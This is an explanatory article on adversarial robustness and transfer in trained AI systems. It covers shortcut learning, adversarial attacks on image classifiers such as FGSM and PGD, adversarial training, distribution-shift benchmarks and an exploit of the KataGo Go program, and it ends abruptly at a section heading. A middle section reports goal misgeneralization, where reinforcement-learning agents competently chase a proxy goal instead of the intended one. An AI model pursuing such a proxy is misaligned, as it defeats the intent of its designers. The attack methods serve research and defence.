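# Adversarial robustness and transfer to novel environments: two barriers to general AI competence

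## Two ways a trained system can fail

Engineers want AI systems to have adversarial robustness and transfer, but often fail to achieve them. A system is adversarially robust if it still performs well on the worst input an opponent can produce within stated limits. An image classifier that labels ordinary photographs correctly can mislabel one that someone has altered too slightly for the eye to notice. Transfer is the ability to apply a learned skill in a novel environment, meaning a place, set of objects or task that was absent from training. A robot that loads the dishwasher in a laboratory can fail with a different dishwasher in a flat. Both failures are barriers to general competence, because a machine meant to work anywhere will encounter unfamiliar places and, eventually, people with a reason to break it.

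### Learning from examples

Engineers train a neural network to recognise a mug by using examples rather than written rules. Each example pairs an input, such as a camera image, with the right output, such as the word "mug" or the arm movement that lifts the mug. An algorithm then adjusts the numbers inside the network, often many millions of them, until the network's outputs match the right ones. The examples come from particular rooms, cameras and times of day. The training distribution is the range of situations behind the examples and how often each situation occurs.

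A network might simply memorise its examples, so engineers shuffle the collection, set part of it aside and test the network on that part after training. This held-out test measures how well the network will do on more of the same kind of data. It shows very little about how the network will do on anything else, because shuffling puts the same coincidences in both parts. If every mug in the engineers' pictures stood on a white counter, that is also true of every mug in the test set, and a network that detects white counters instead of mugs gets a perfect score.

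Robots rarely operate in the same conditions they were trained in. In *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) point out that people's homes invariably differ from the laboratory or simulator where engineers train a household robot's policy, the learned function that turns the robot's observations into its next action. Such a difference is called a distribution shift when nobody has chosen it to cause failure. For example, a drone whose vision model was trained on daytime images may have to fly at night, or a pedestrian detector may be used in a country with more pedestrians. The robot itself can also change, as when a drone's motors wear and its learned model of flight becomes inaccurate. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no agreed definition of "out of distribution" data, so a claim that a system transfers to new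 environments means little unless it specifies what was new.

### Three measures of error

Write $f$ for the learned function, $x$ for a scene and $y$ for the right answer to it. Let the loss $\ell(f(x),y)$ be 1 when the answer is wrong and 0 when it is right. If $P$ is the training distribution, the average error on it is

$$R_P(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big],$$

which is simply the share of scenes from $P$ that $f$ gets wrong. The held-out test estimates this number. Now let $Q$ be a new distribution, for instance scenes from homes that were absent from training. The average error there is

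$$R_Q(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big].$$

An opponent changes more than the subscript. For each scene $x$, let $A(x)$ be the allowed set: every altered scene that the opponent may produce from $x$ without changing the right answer. It might contain all images whose pixels differ from the original by less than one per cent, or all the ways of rearranging a kitchen in five minutes. The worst-case error is

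$$R_{\text{adv}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{x'\in A(x)}\ell(f(x'),y)\Big].$$

Adversarial robustness measures a system's worst case. A scene counts as a failure if even one allowed alteration makes the system err, however rarely that alteration would occur by chance.

If the opponent may also leave a scene unchanged, $R_{\text{adv}}$ is never smaller than $R_P$. It can be larger or smaller than $R_Q$. But if every scene in $Q$ were an allowed alteration of some scene in $P$, with the scenes in their original proportions, then $R_Q$ could not exceed $R_{\text{adv}}$, and robustness against the opponent would guarantee transfer as well. An allowed set of faint pixel changes falls far short of this condition, because changes that small cannot turn one kitchen into another. As a compromise, some researchers train for the worst distribution within a region around $P$. Sinha and colleagues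 note that it is often unclear how large to make the region, and choosing $A(x)$ raises the same problem.

### Four toy controllers

A household robot might have to judge whether a stove is on. Controller A assumes the stove is on if there is a pan on it. In the training households, people put their pans away after cooking, so this cue is right in 95% of scenes. In new homes, people leave pans wherever they like, and the cue is right half the time, no better than guessing. Controller B uses the stove's indicator lamp, which is sometimes hidden by a kettle but is right in 90% of scenes in both the training households and new homes.

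A team that chooses based on the held-out test will choose A, which is the wrong choice for every home outside the data.

Controller C is far better than either. It fails in only one situation in a thousand, both at home and away, when a striped tea towel hangs over the front of the stove. It scores 99.9% on both averages, but 0% against an opponent who can always hang up the towel. Ordinary testing could easily miss this failure, because a test on 1,000 random scenes has about a 37% chance of containing no towel, in which case C gets a perfect score. C can fail without a distribution shift. Sinha and colleagues note that a model may do badly on rare inputs even when the test and training distributions are identical, because a finite set of examples contains too few of them.

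Controller D was trained extensively to withstand faint image changes, all in one kitchen. It makes few errors on altered images of that kitchen but performs poorly in a different one.

| Controller | Right on training scenes | Right in new homes | Right against an opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (pan) | 95% | 50% | 0% if the opponent may move the pan |
| B (lamp) | 90% | 90% | 0% if the opponent may hide or fake the lamp |
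| C (towel) | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0% if the opponent may hang the towel |
| D (one kitchen) | high | low | high, for faint image changes only |

With A, a single bad cue causes both failures: new households misplace the pan by accident and an opponent does so on purpose. With C and D the failures come apart, in opposite directions. B shows that good transfer is no protection once somebody can tamper with the cue. (B's 90% is also less comfortable than it looks, since errors pile up when a chore takes many decisions in a row.)

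### Shortcuts

Controller A has taken a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on held-out data from the same source as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically from it. In the paper's example, a three-layer network was trained to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new pictures with the same arrangement. But it had learned position, so its performance fell to random guessing when the researchers broke the link between shape and position.

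The network classified its training pictures correctly, but at least three rules fit those pictures equally well: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the examples singles out shape, which people favour because they already know what a star is. The network's design also matters. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have learned the position shortcut, because it applies the same detectors across the whole image.

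They also cite a medical case with the same structure. A classifier detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token that appears on the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate. Sinha and colleagues give a similar example of a robot that identifies objects by their background, which may recognise a pan in a kitchen but miss the same pan on a sofa.

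Geirhos and colleagues doubted that more data alone would fix this, because large datasets also contain systematic coincidences. Two years later, Sinha and colleagues reported that transfer often improves most when larger models train on larger and more diverse data. The two positions are compatible if the improvement comes from diversity. A million more pictures of tidy kitchens would not improve Controller A, but a few hundred of untidy kitchens would make the pan an unreliable cue. Because a system can do better on shifted data just by being more accurate overall, researchers measure effective robustness, the accuracy on shifted data beyond what accuracy on ordinary test data predicts.

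Shortcuts also give the best reason to suspect that the two barriers are one. Geirhos and colleagues describe an adversarial attack as a test of one specific model on the shifted data that is worst for it, and they attribute adversarial inputs "at least partly" to shortcut learning. Shortcuts can't be the whole explanation, because Controller C has a hole even though it relies on no misleading cue.

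### How new is new?

New situations differ in how far they depart from what a system has seen before. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) grades generalization by how much novelty a system can handle. Local generalization is the ability to handle new cases from a known distribution, for a known set of tasks, after dense sampling of examples. For instance, a classifier can sort unseen photographs of cats and dogs. Chollet also calls this grade "robustness", which is different from robustness against an opponent. Broad generalization is the ability to handle a whole category of tasks and environments without further human help, including situations the system's makers could not have foreseen. His example is a domestic robot that can make a cup of coffee in a random kitchen. Extreme generalization is the ability to handle entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with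 earlier ones. In 2019, he counted humans, and possibly some other species, as the only examples.

A held-out test measures the local grade of generalization. Whether $R_Q$ measures a higher grade depends on a distinction Chollet draws between situations that are new only to the system and those that are also new to its developers. For example, a kitchen may be new to a robot whose developers have filmed five hundred others like it and know roughly what to expect. Chollet argues that, given unlimited training data, developers can "buy" almost any level of skill at a task, and that the score then doesn't show how far the system could generalize by itself.

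His scale orders situations by their distance from past experience and does not account for an opponent. The tea towel that makes Controller C fail is quite close to that experience.

### Lost skill and misdirected skill

So far "failure" has meant a wrong answer, but a system that acts can also fail by competently doing something other than what was intended. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test generalization. A character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles, which are fatal to touch, to reach a single coin at the far right. Only the coin earns a reward. A program can generate any number of levels, though Chollet counts success on new ones as only local generalization, because the same program generates them all.

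In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on such levels by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), then moved the coin. The agents still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In training, going right and getting the coin had earned exactly the same reward, so the reward did not favor either one. Langosco and colleagues call this failure goal misgeneralization, as opposed to a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

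A success rate alone can hide the difference. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The coin often lies on the route, and the small gap may only reflect that the standard agent is better at staying alive.

Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent had learned to go right or to go to the end wall, since either would have explained its behaviour. They made the wall permeable, and the agent ran straight through all 114 times it reached the wall. Oddly, the agent's critic, which estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values to positions at the wall, so it had learned a different substitute for the coin from the part of the agent that chose its actions.

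Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced this failure. A separate paper with a similar title, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level could find coins anywhere. Such a small change is not always enough. In a maze game that Langosco and colleagues also tried, where the goal was a piece of cheese, the agent kept using the corner as a guide until they scattered the cheese over quite a large region.

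*2-D Robustness* concludes that robustness has two axes, one for capabilities and one for goals, and that a system with robust capabilities but fragile goals can be worse than one that is less robust on both. For example, a household robot that efficiently throws away everything on the wrong table does more harm than one that freezes in an unfamiliar kitchen. The two kinds of failure are sometimes hard to tell apart. Readers of the essay disagreed about whether a classifier that mislabels a doctored picture of a panda lacks skill or has the wrong objective, and Langosco and colleagues agree that the distinction is hard to draw in systems that only classify.

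### What counts as general competence

How much either barrier matters depends on what we expect a general system to do. The forecasting site Metaculus asks, "When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?" Its criteria require a single unified system to have robotic abilities of the kind needed to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, and to reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which human judges try to expose it as a machine.

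Google DeepMind's best-known definition of AGI leaves out physical tasks. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) plan for AI at "Level 4", which means matching or exceeding the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The level comes from a scheme that Morris and colleagues published in 2023. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), that scheme treats physical ability as adding to a system's generality but doesn't require it. In a more recent framework from the same company, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) list ten cognitive faculties and include control of a body or robot under one of them, "generation". They expect a system with a significant weakness in any of the ten to fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do.

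The non-physical definition excludes unfamiliar kitchens but still covers transfer, because the scheme's notion of "general" includes learning new skills, as the table in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) shows. Opponents still matter under this definition, but it barely accounts for them. A percentile of human performance is usually an average over tasks, and Controller C would score very well on it. Metaculus includes an opponent in the conversation test, but not in the robot's Ferrari assembly task.

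Definitions that include physical work put far more weight on transfer. *Physical AI* (2026) requires a "physical AGI" to act effectively across tasks, environments and robot bodies, and to learn more where its knowledge runs out, without being redesigned for each task. Much of robotics is far from this. Epoch AI, a research organisation, finds in a review of robot performance that navigation is already in commercial use, with robots delivering food in several cities, while most tasks that involve handling or assembling objects remain largely in the laboratory. Even a perfect score on a broad battery of tests would not show that a system can work in a particular kitchen or street. Burnell and colleagues insist that a developer who deploys a system in a specific setting must also test the whole system on the tasks it will do there.

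## Image classifiers under small manipulations and natural change

Image classifiers allow the clearest comparison of the two barriers because researchers have tested the same networks against adversarial attacks and on unfamiliar photographs. Most of this work uses three labelled image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes).

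In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that they could reliably fool neural networks by altering pictures, sometimes too slightly to see. A picture altered to fool one network often fooled others that had a different design or different training pictures. Researchers first guessed that the cause was the extreme non-linearity of deep networks. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued instead that the networks were too linear.

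### How tiny changes add up

A linear classifier multiplies each number in a picture by a weight and adds up the results. If the sum is positive the label is "cat", and otherwise "dog". Suppose an opponent may change each of the $n$ numbers by at most $\varepsilon$. To push the sum down as far as possible, the opponent lowers every number with a positive weight and raises every number with a negative one. The sum then changes by

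$$-\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i|=-\varepsilon m n,$$

where $w_i$ are the weights and $m$ is their average size. The limit $\varepsilon$ applies to each number separately, but the damage grows with $n$.

A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel has $n = 150{,}528$. Suppose the colour values run from 0 to 1, $m$ is 0.01, and $\varepsilon$ is 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can store. Each change then moves the sum by about 0.00004, and together they move it by 5.9. This shift turns a sum of +3, which a logistic classifier converts into 95% confidence in "cat", into −2.9, or about 95% confidence in "dog".

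Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, so they would typically move the sum by only 0.015. Their combined effect grows with $\sqrt n$ instead of $n$. A classifier can therefore be accurate on images from a noisy camera and still misclassify images that an opponent has deliberately altered.

An MNIST digit is a 28-by-28 image with only 784 pixel values, so with the same weights the sum would move by only 0.03, and attacks need larger changes to each pixel. Goodfellow and colleagues changed each pixel by up to a quarter of its full range. A linear classifier that had told 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate then misclassified 99% of the altered images, although people could still read the digits easily.

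A deep network has no single list of weights to push against, but an opponent can calculate how its loss would change with each number in the picture. Engineers already do nearly the same calculation in training, where they need to know how the loss changes with the weights. The fast gradient sign method then moves every number by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss $L$:

$$x'=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big),$$

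where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. With this single step, Goodfellow and colleagues made a deep network mislabel 89.4% of MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

Later evidence has challenged the explanation for the attack more than the attack itself. If deep networks fail because they are linear, a picture and its altered version should lie in one region where the network behaves linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found them in different regions, with significantly more non-linearity in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. Adding up tiny effects still explains how so small a change can affect the output so much, but not which learned patterns make the network so sensitive.

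### Training against the attack

One defense is to train classifiers on attacked images. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained on a mix of attacked and ordinary images, the error rate under attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size barely helped, as one would expect if random changes cancel out.

That network had only practised against a one-step attack, however. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started instead from the guarantee they wanted, which was a low loss under every allowed change:

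$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

Here $S$ is the set of changes the opponent may make. The expression is the worst-case error $R_{\text{adv}}$ with a smooth loss in place of a count of mistakes. The inner maximum is the opponent's problem and the outer minimum is the engineer's. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues let each colour value move by up to 8 of its 255 levels, and alternated between the two problems:

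1. Take a batch of training pictures and move each one to a random point within the limit.
2. Calculate which direction raises the loss for each colour value, and shift the value 2 levels that way. Pull back any value that has strayed more than 8 levels from the original.
3. Repeat the shift until it has happened seven times.
4. Keep the original labels, and adjust the network's weights to lower the loss on the altered pictures.
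5. Go on to the next batch, and work out new attacks against the adjusted network.

The attack in steps 1 to 3 is called projected gradient descent (PGD). Training with it takes more computation because each weight update requires about eight gradient calculations instead of one.

Adjusting the weights in step 4 also changes which attack is worst. According to Danskin's theorem, this does no harm if the loss is smooth and the attack used is the worst one. Neither condition strictly holds for these networks, but the loss under attack still fell steadily. To test whether PGD finds the worst attack, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five pictures and always ended up with nearly the same loss. They conjectured that no attack based on gradients would do much better, and the restarts are good evidence for this, though not proof.

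Their adversarially trained network labelled 87.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. The same design reached 95.2% on ordinary pictures after ordinary training. On MNIST, accuracy was 98.8% without an attack and 89.3% under the strongest attack. Network size mattered a great deal. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes failed to learn the task and assigned every picture to one class.

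Robust accuracy is measured only against the attacks someone has tried, so a better attack can only lower it. In the talk *Deep Learning: (still) Not Robust*, Carlini describes re-examining 13 defences from leading conferences of 2018 to 2020 with his collaborators. They broke all 13, reducing accuracy under attack to roughly 0%. Even a defence that survives covers only the set $S$ its makers chose. In Go, for example, adversarial training left systems vulnerable to attacks it had not included.

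### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that attacks exploit patterns that really do predict the label. Let $y$ be +1 or −1, and let a feature $f$ be any function that turns a picture into a number. The feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still agrees after the opponent has done its worst:

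$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]\ge\rho>0,\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in S}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0.$$

A feature that meets only the condition on the left is useful but fragile. As with shortcuts, a classifier under ordinary training learns any useful feature available, whether that is "has ears" or a faint texture that happens to be common in pictures of cats.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues imperceptibly altered each picture in the CIFAR-10 training set until a trained network assigned it a randomly chosen class, then labelled the picture with that class. A picture of a dog might be labelled "cat", for example, and a person would find nearly every label wrong. They then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered pictures with correct labels. It classified 63.3% correctly, compared with 10% expected from guessing and 95.3% after normal training.

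Gabriel Goh later found that a few visible cues had leaked into that collection. A harder version of the experiment avoids this problem. Ilyas and colleagues moved every class to one fixed wrong class (all dogs to "cat", for instance), so anything the network learned from visible shapes would mislead it on the real test. It still scored 43.7%, so the faint alterations toward "cat" must have carried information about real cats.

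This also explains why attacks carry over from one network to another, since networks that train on similar pictures pick up similar fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled pictures. The designs that learned most from them were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial pictures.

This does not prove that every attack works through such features. Ilyas and colleagues themselves cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial images from which a network could learn nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and treats them as blind spots in one set of weights. They resemble the tea towel that defeats Controller C.

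Researchers also disagree about what the fragile features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, which an opponent can alter without changing the rest of the animal. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they should count as features. It argues that if they were as useful as natural features, a network should be able to learn good general representations of images from them alone. It adds that the relabelling experiment tested them only on the labelled task they came from.

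### The price in data and accuracy

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes an adversarially trained network that resisted attacks mainly on the pictures it had trained on. It classified the CIFAR-10 training pictures almost perfectly, even under attack, but on test pictures its accuracy was about 87% without an attack and 47% with one.

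They explained this with two classes of points in $d$ dimensions, one scattered around a centre $\theta^*$ and the other around $-\theta^*$. Each coordinate of the centre is about 1 in size, and the noise in each can be as large as about $d^{1/4}$. If a learner estimates the centre from a single example, each coordinate of the estimate is mostly noise, but the errors cancel when the classifier adds up all $d$ coordinates, so one example is enough for 99% accuracy.

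An opponent can push every coordinate in the direction of the learner's error, so that the errors add up. The learner then has to make each coordinate accurate. Averaging $n$ examples shrinks the noise in a coordinate to $d^{1/4}/\sqrt n$, and the opponent's push, which is roughly $\varepsilon$ times that noise, has to stay below the signal of 1:

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{d^{1/4}}{\sqrt n}\lesssim 1\quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\gtrsim\varepsilon^2\sqrt d.$$

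Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning algorithm can do much better than this. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, the number of examples needed grows with the square root of the number of dimensions, whereas a single example is enough without an adversary.

The result depends heavily on the type of data. When every coordinate is either +1 or −1, a classifier can first round each number to the nearer value, which removes small changes and most of the need for extra training data. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, which probably explains why digits were so much easier to defend than photographs. *It Is All About Data*, a 2023 survey, finds the same dependence in later work.

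More data wouldn't help if the two problems had different best answers. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a case where the best answers differ. One strong feature matches the label 95% of the time. Each of $d$ weak features points towards the right label by $\eta$ on average, with random noise of standard deviation 1. If $d$ is 10,000 and $\eta$ is 0.03, the average of the weak features is 0.03 in the right direction with noise of only 0.01, so it gives the right label 99.9% of the time. But an opponent who can shift each feature by 0.06 can turn +0.03 into −0.03, which makes the average wrong 99.9% of the time.

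A more sophisticated classifier can't avoid this problem. In some inputs, the strong feature points to class A and the weak ones point to class B. In ordinary data, such an input is almost always a B whose strong feature is wrong, as it is for 5% of Bs. A classifier with 99% accuracy can therefore label at most a fifth of these inputs "A". Under attack, 95% of As look exactly like these inputs, and the classifier gets at most a fifth of them right, so its robust accuracy can't exceed 19%, however much data it trains on.

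Real photographs need not behave like this. Ilyas and colleagues describe similar artificial data for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, though only robust training finds it. People also recognise animals well, and faint pixel changes do not mislead them. On CIFAR-10 the trade-off has shrunk. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the most robust network it evaluated classified 93.2% of ordinary pictures correctly and 70.7% under attack, with the same limit of 8 levels that Mądry and colleagues had used. Both figures had risen since 2017, although the comparison is rough because the attacks and networks differed. Li and colleagues also found that extra training pictures increased robustness, and that synthetic pictures worked about as well as real ones. This fits the data explanation better than a fixed trade-off, but either could still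 be the cause of the remaining gap of more than 20 percentage points.

### The nearest error

Adversarial inputs may need no special explanation. Gilmer's talk *The Robustness Problem*, which draws on his work with Nic Ford and others, describes an adversarial input as the error nearest to a given picture. If a classifier makes any mistakes on noisy versions of the picture, one of those mistakes must be the nearest, and in high dimensions it is very near.

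Random noise of size $\sigma$ in each of the picture's 150,528 colour values has a total length of about $\sigma\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or $388\sigma$. If the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat around the picture, almost all of this noise runs parallel to it. Only the part perpendicular to the boundary can cause an error, and its typical size is $\sigma$. For 1% of noisy pictures to be misclassified, the boundary must be $2.33\sigma$ away. When the noise has a total length of 79, $\sigma$ is 0.20 and the distance is 0.47, close to the 0.5 that Gilmer gives. A chosen change can therefore cause an error even if it is over 150 times shorter than random noise that causes errors 1% of the time.

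By the same calculation, moving the boundary ten times further away would require engineers to cut the error rate under that noise from 1% to less than one in $10^{100}$, which is too low for any ordinary test to measure.

The argument assumes that the boundary is flat and that errors exist, but it does not explain where the errors come from. It is compatible with fragile features, which may cause the errors. Gilmer concluded that the distance to the nearest error is not a useful measure of robustness and that the field should study distribution shift instead, but many researchers on adversarial inputs would reject this conclusion.

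### The same models on new photographs

If attacks and new photographs expose the same weakness, a network that resists one should cope better with the other. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions. The synthetic conditions altered existing pictures with noise, blur, simulated fog or PGD attacks, while the natural ones used only unmodified images. These included ImageNetV2, a new test set that another team collected by following ImageNet's original process as closely as it could, and ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in a variety of scenes.

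All 78 standard networks did worse on ImageNetV2 than on the original ImageNet test. People do about equally well on both, so the new pictures weren't simply harder. On suitably scaled axes, the networks' scores on the two tests fell almost exactly on a straight line ($r^2=1.00$). A line fit nearly as well when ObjectNet scores were compared with original ImageNet scores ($r^2=0.95$).

This line matters for judging any repair. Suppose one network scores 80% on the original test and 75% on the new one, and another scores 90% and 76%. The second does better on new photographs, but only by one point, and with its higher ordinary score one would have expected more. For a network $f$, Taori and colleagues calculate effective robustness as

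$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{old}}(f)\big),$$

where $\beta$ is the accuracy on new photographs that the line predicts from the old score. A repair also has to raise accuracy on the new photographs in absolute terms. Otherwise a network could earn a high $\rho$ just by getting worse on the old test.

By this measure, most of the repairs did not improve robustness to natural shifts. A network's effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was only weakly correlated with its effective robustness to synthetic corruptions ($r=0.24$) and almost uncorrelated with its effective robustness to PGD attacks ($r=-0.05$).

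Adversarially trained networks did beat the line on some tests. On two that used neighbouring video frames, which look alike to people but change a network's answer, they beat it by 6.7 and 4.9 points on average. However, they had lost so much ordinary accuracy that similar networks without this training usually still did better on the difficult frames. On ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions, an adversarially trained network beat the line by 22.7 points and also gained 5.7 points in absolute accuracy. Adversarial training can therefore help with natural change, even though the correlation on one test set was near zero.

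### What larger and more varied data changed

More training data was the only intervention that helped across several natural shifts, and the gains were small. One large network, trained with the help of 300 million extra images, lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, compared with the 8.6 the line predicted. Another network that used the same images did slightly worse than predicted, so the quantity of data alone can't explain the gains.

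In a later talk, Carlini names CLIP, an OpenAI network that learned to match pictures with their captions, as a model that helped. A user can describe ImageNet's classes in words and have CLIP sort the photographs without any training on ImageNet's own examples. Here "zero-shot" means that the labelled collection was new to the network, though the kinds of objects in it were not.

Researchers dispute the cause of CLIP's robustness because CLIP differed from earlier networks in several ways at once. It was trained on more pictures and more varied ones, with captions instead of fixed labels, and it was not trained on ImageNet. The results of Taori and colleagues make variety a stronger candidate than quantity, but they can't separate the effect of variety from that of captions. The lack of ImageNet training also complicates the measurement, because CLIP can't use patterns that happen to hold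 only in ImageNet. Some of its distance above the line may therefore reflect a lower score on the ImageNet test.

Large web collections contain paintings, sculptures, and photographs from odd angles. If the variety of the training data is the explanation, a network trained on such a collection may do well on ImageNet-R because renditions are no longer new to it. The result is still valuable to the network's users, but it is closer to what Chollet calls buying skill with data than to an ability to handle the unforeseen.

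### Attacks on pictures that have also shifted

An image classifier in use may face an attack and an unfamiliar scene at the same time. Li and colleagues tested this combination on 706 networks, nearly all trained to resist attacks. They attacked images from natural variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, as well as images altered by one of 15 kinds of corruption. In separate tests, they used images from the original datasets with six attacks that the training had not covered. Some of these attacks only raised the limit on how much the image could change, while others shifted colours or bent the image slightly.

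| Training pictures and limit on the attack | Average fall in robust accuracy on shifted pictures | Average fall under unfamiliar attacks | Predicted ceiling on shifted pictures | Predicted ceiling under unfamiliar attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, limit on each colour value | 18 points | 18 points | 66% | 52% |
| CIFAR-10, limit on total change | 20 points | 42 points | 71% | 35% |
| ImageNet, limit on each colour value | 27 points | 22 points | 43% | 52% |

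The network that scored 70.7% on familiar pictures under a familiar attack fell to 44.4% on shifted pictures and 35.8% under unfamiliar attacks. Some drops were also much larger than the average suggests. When Gaussian noise was added to the pictures, one training method lost 46 points, while the average network lost 9.

Under most shifts, robust accuracy before and after the shift again followed a straight line. Li and colleagues calculated the ceilings in the table by extending this line to a hypothetical network with perfect robustness on familiar images. For fog on ImageNet, ten extra points of robust accuracy on familiar images corresponded to about one extra point on foggy images. The ceilings are projections for current methods rather than hard limits, because they extrapolate far beyond any existing network and the networks that strayed from the line were mostly the best ones.

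Some methods already handle unfamiliar attacks better than the trend line predicts. One network ranked only 70th under the familiar attack, with 53.8% accuracy, but its 46.2% accuracy under unfamiliar attacks was over ten points higher than that of the top-ranked network.

### One problem or two

The argument that small manipulations and natural change pose a single problem starts with the shortcuts networks learn. Gilmer holds that the spurious correlations a network relies on determine what will make it fail. Fragile features fit this description well, since they can cause errors by accident or through deliberate manipulation. On this view, researchers who concentrate on tiny pixel changes are studying one unusual part of a larger problem.

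Theory gives this view some support. Schmidt and colleagues proved a lower bound that requires only one fixed change per class, so it also applies to a sufficiently unlucky shift, even if no opponent is reacting to the classifier. Experiments support the view where the shift resembles the attack. Adversarial training helps with noise and with tiny differences between video frames, since both make small changes across the image.

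Gilmer's account also predicts where that help will stop. Adversarial training makes a network rely less on fine detail and more on broad patterns of light and dark, so the network copes better with noise, which disturbs the detail, and worse with fog, which disturbs the broad patterns. Problems with the same cause may therefore need different fixes, which makes the near-zero correlation in Taori and colleagues' data weaker evidence against the one-problem view than it first appears.

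The best evidence that adversarial robustness and transfer are separate problems comes from networks that solve only one of them. Li and colleagues tested CARD-Deck, which led a public ranking for resistance to common corruptions. It labelled 96.5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures correctly and 83.5% of shifted ones, better than any adversarially trained network in the same comparison, but under attack it labelled only 1.0% correctly. An engineer who wants resistance to attacks has to train for it specifically, even when the network already transfers well.

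Unlike weather, an opponent also responds to repairs. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-A from natural photographs that a ResNet-50 network had mislabelled. Weaker networks scored close to chance on it, but among stronger ones each extra point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. Mistakes collected from an old network soon stop being a hard test for new ones. An opponent would collect new mistakes, and the 13 defences Carlini broke show how well that can work.

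In the image data, the two failures probably share much of their cause, but engineers should plan a separate fix for each and test the fixes separately. For both problems, Carlini recommends training on more data and on the distribution shift you care about. The second recommendation only works if you know in advance which shift to expect.

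## A superhuman Go program beaten by a weak opponent

KataGo, a program for the board game Go that the programmer David Wu published in 2019, became far stronger than any human by playing against itself. It faced an opponent in every training game, whereas image classifiers face one only if engineers add it. This skill and practice did not make KataGo adversarially robust. Researchers trained another program that beat it almost every time, even though that program loses to amateurs.

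### How KataGo learns

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. For any position, KataGo's neural network gives a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. Before each move, the program also searches by following promising lines of play, using the network to evaluate the resulting positions, and spending more time on moves that lead to good ones. Programmers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program explores per move.

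KataGo trains by playing against itself. Its network learns to predict which moves the search rated best and which side won. As the network improves, so does the search, which then produces better training examples.

An idealised version of self-play provably converges to a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. A real program mostly learns to fix the weaknesses that its own copy exploits. The gap between a strategy $\pi$ and an unbeatable one is its exploitability. If the players swap colours equally often, two perfect players each win half their games, so

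$$\text{expl}(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}\Pr[\pi'\text{ beats }\pi]-\tfrac12.$$

Exploitability is the Go version of the worst-case error $R_{\text{adv}}$, with the maximum taken over opponents instead of altered pictures. Go has about $10^{172}$ possible positions, so nobody can calculate this maximum. But if an opponent wins more than half its games, exploitability is at least as high as that win rate.

### An opponent for one program

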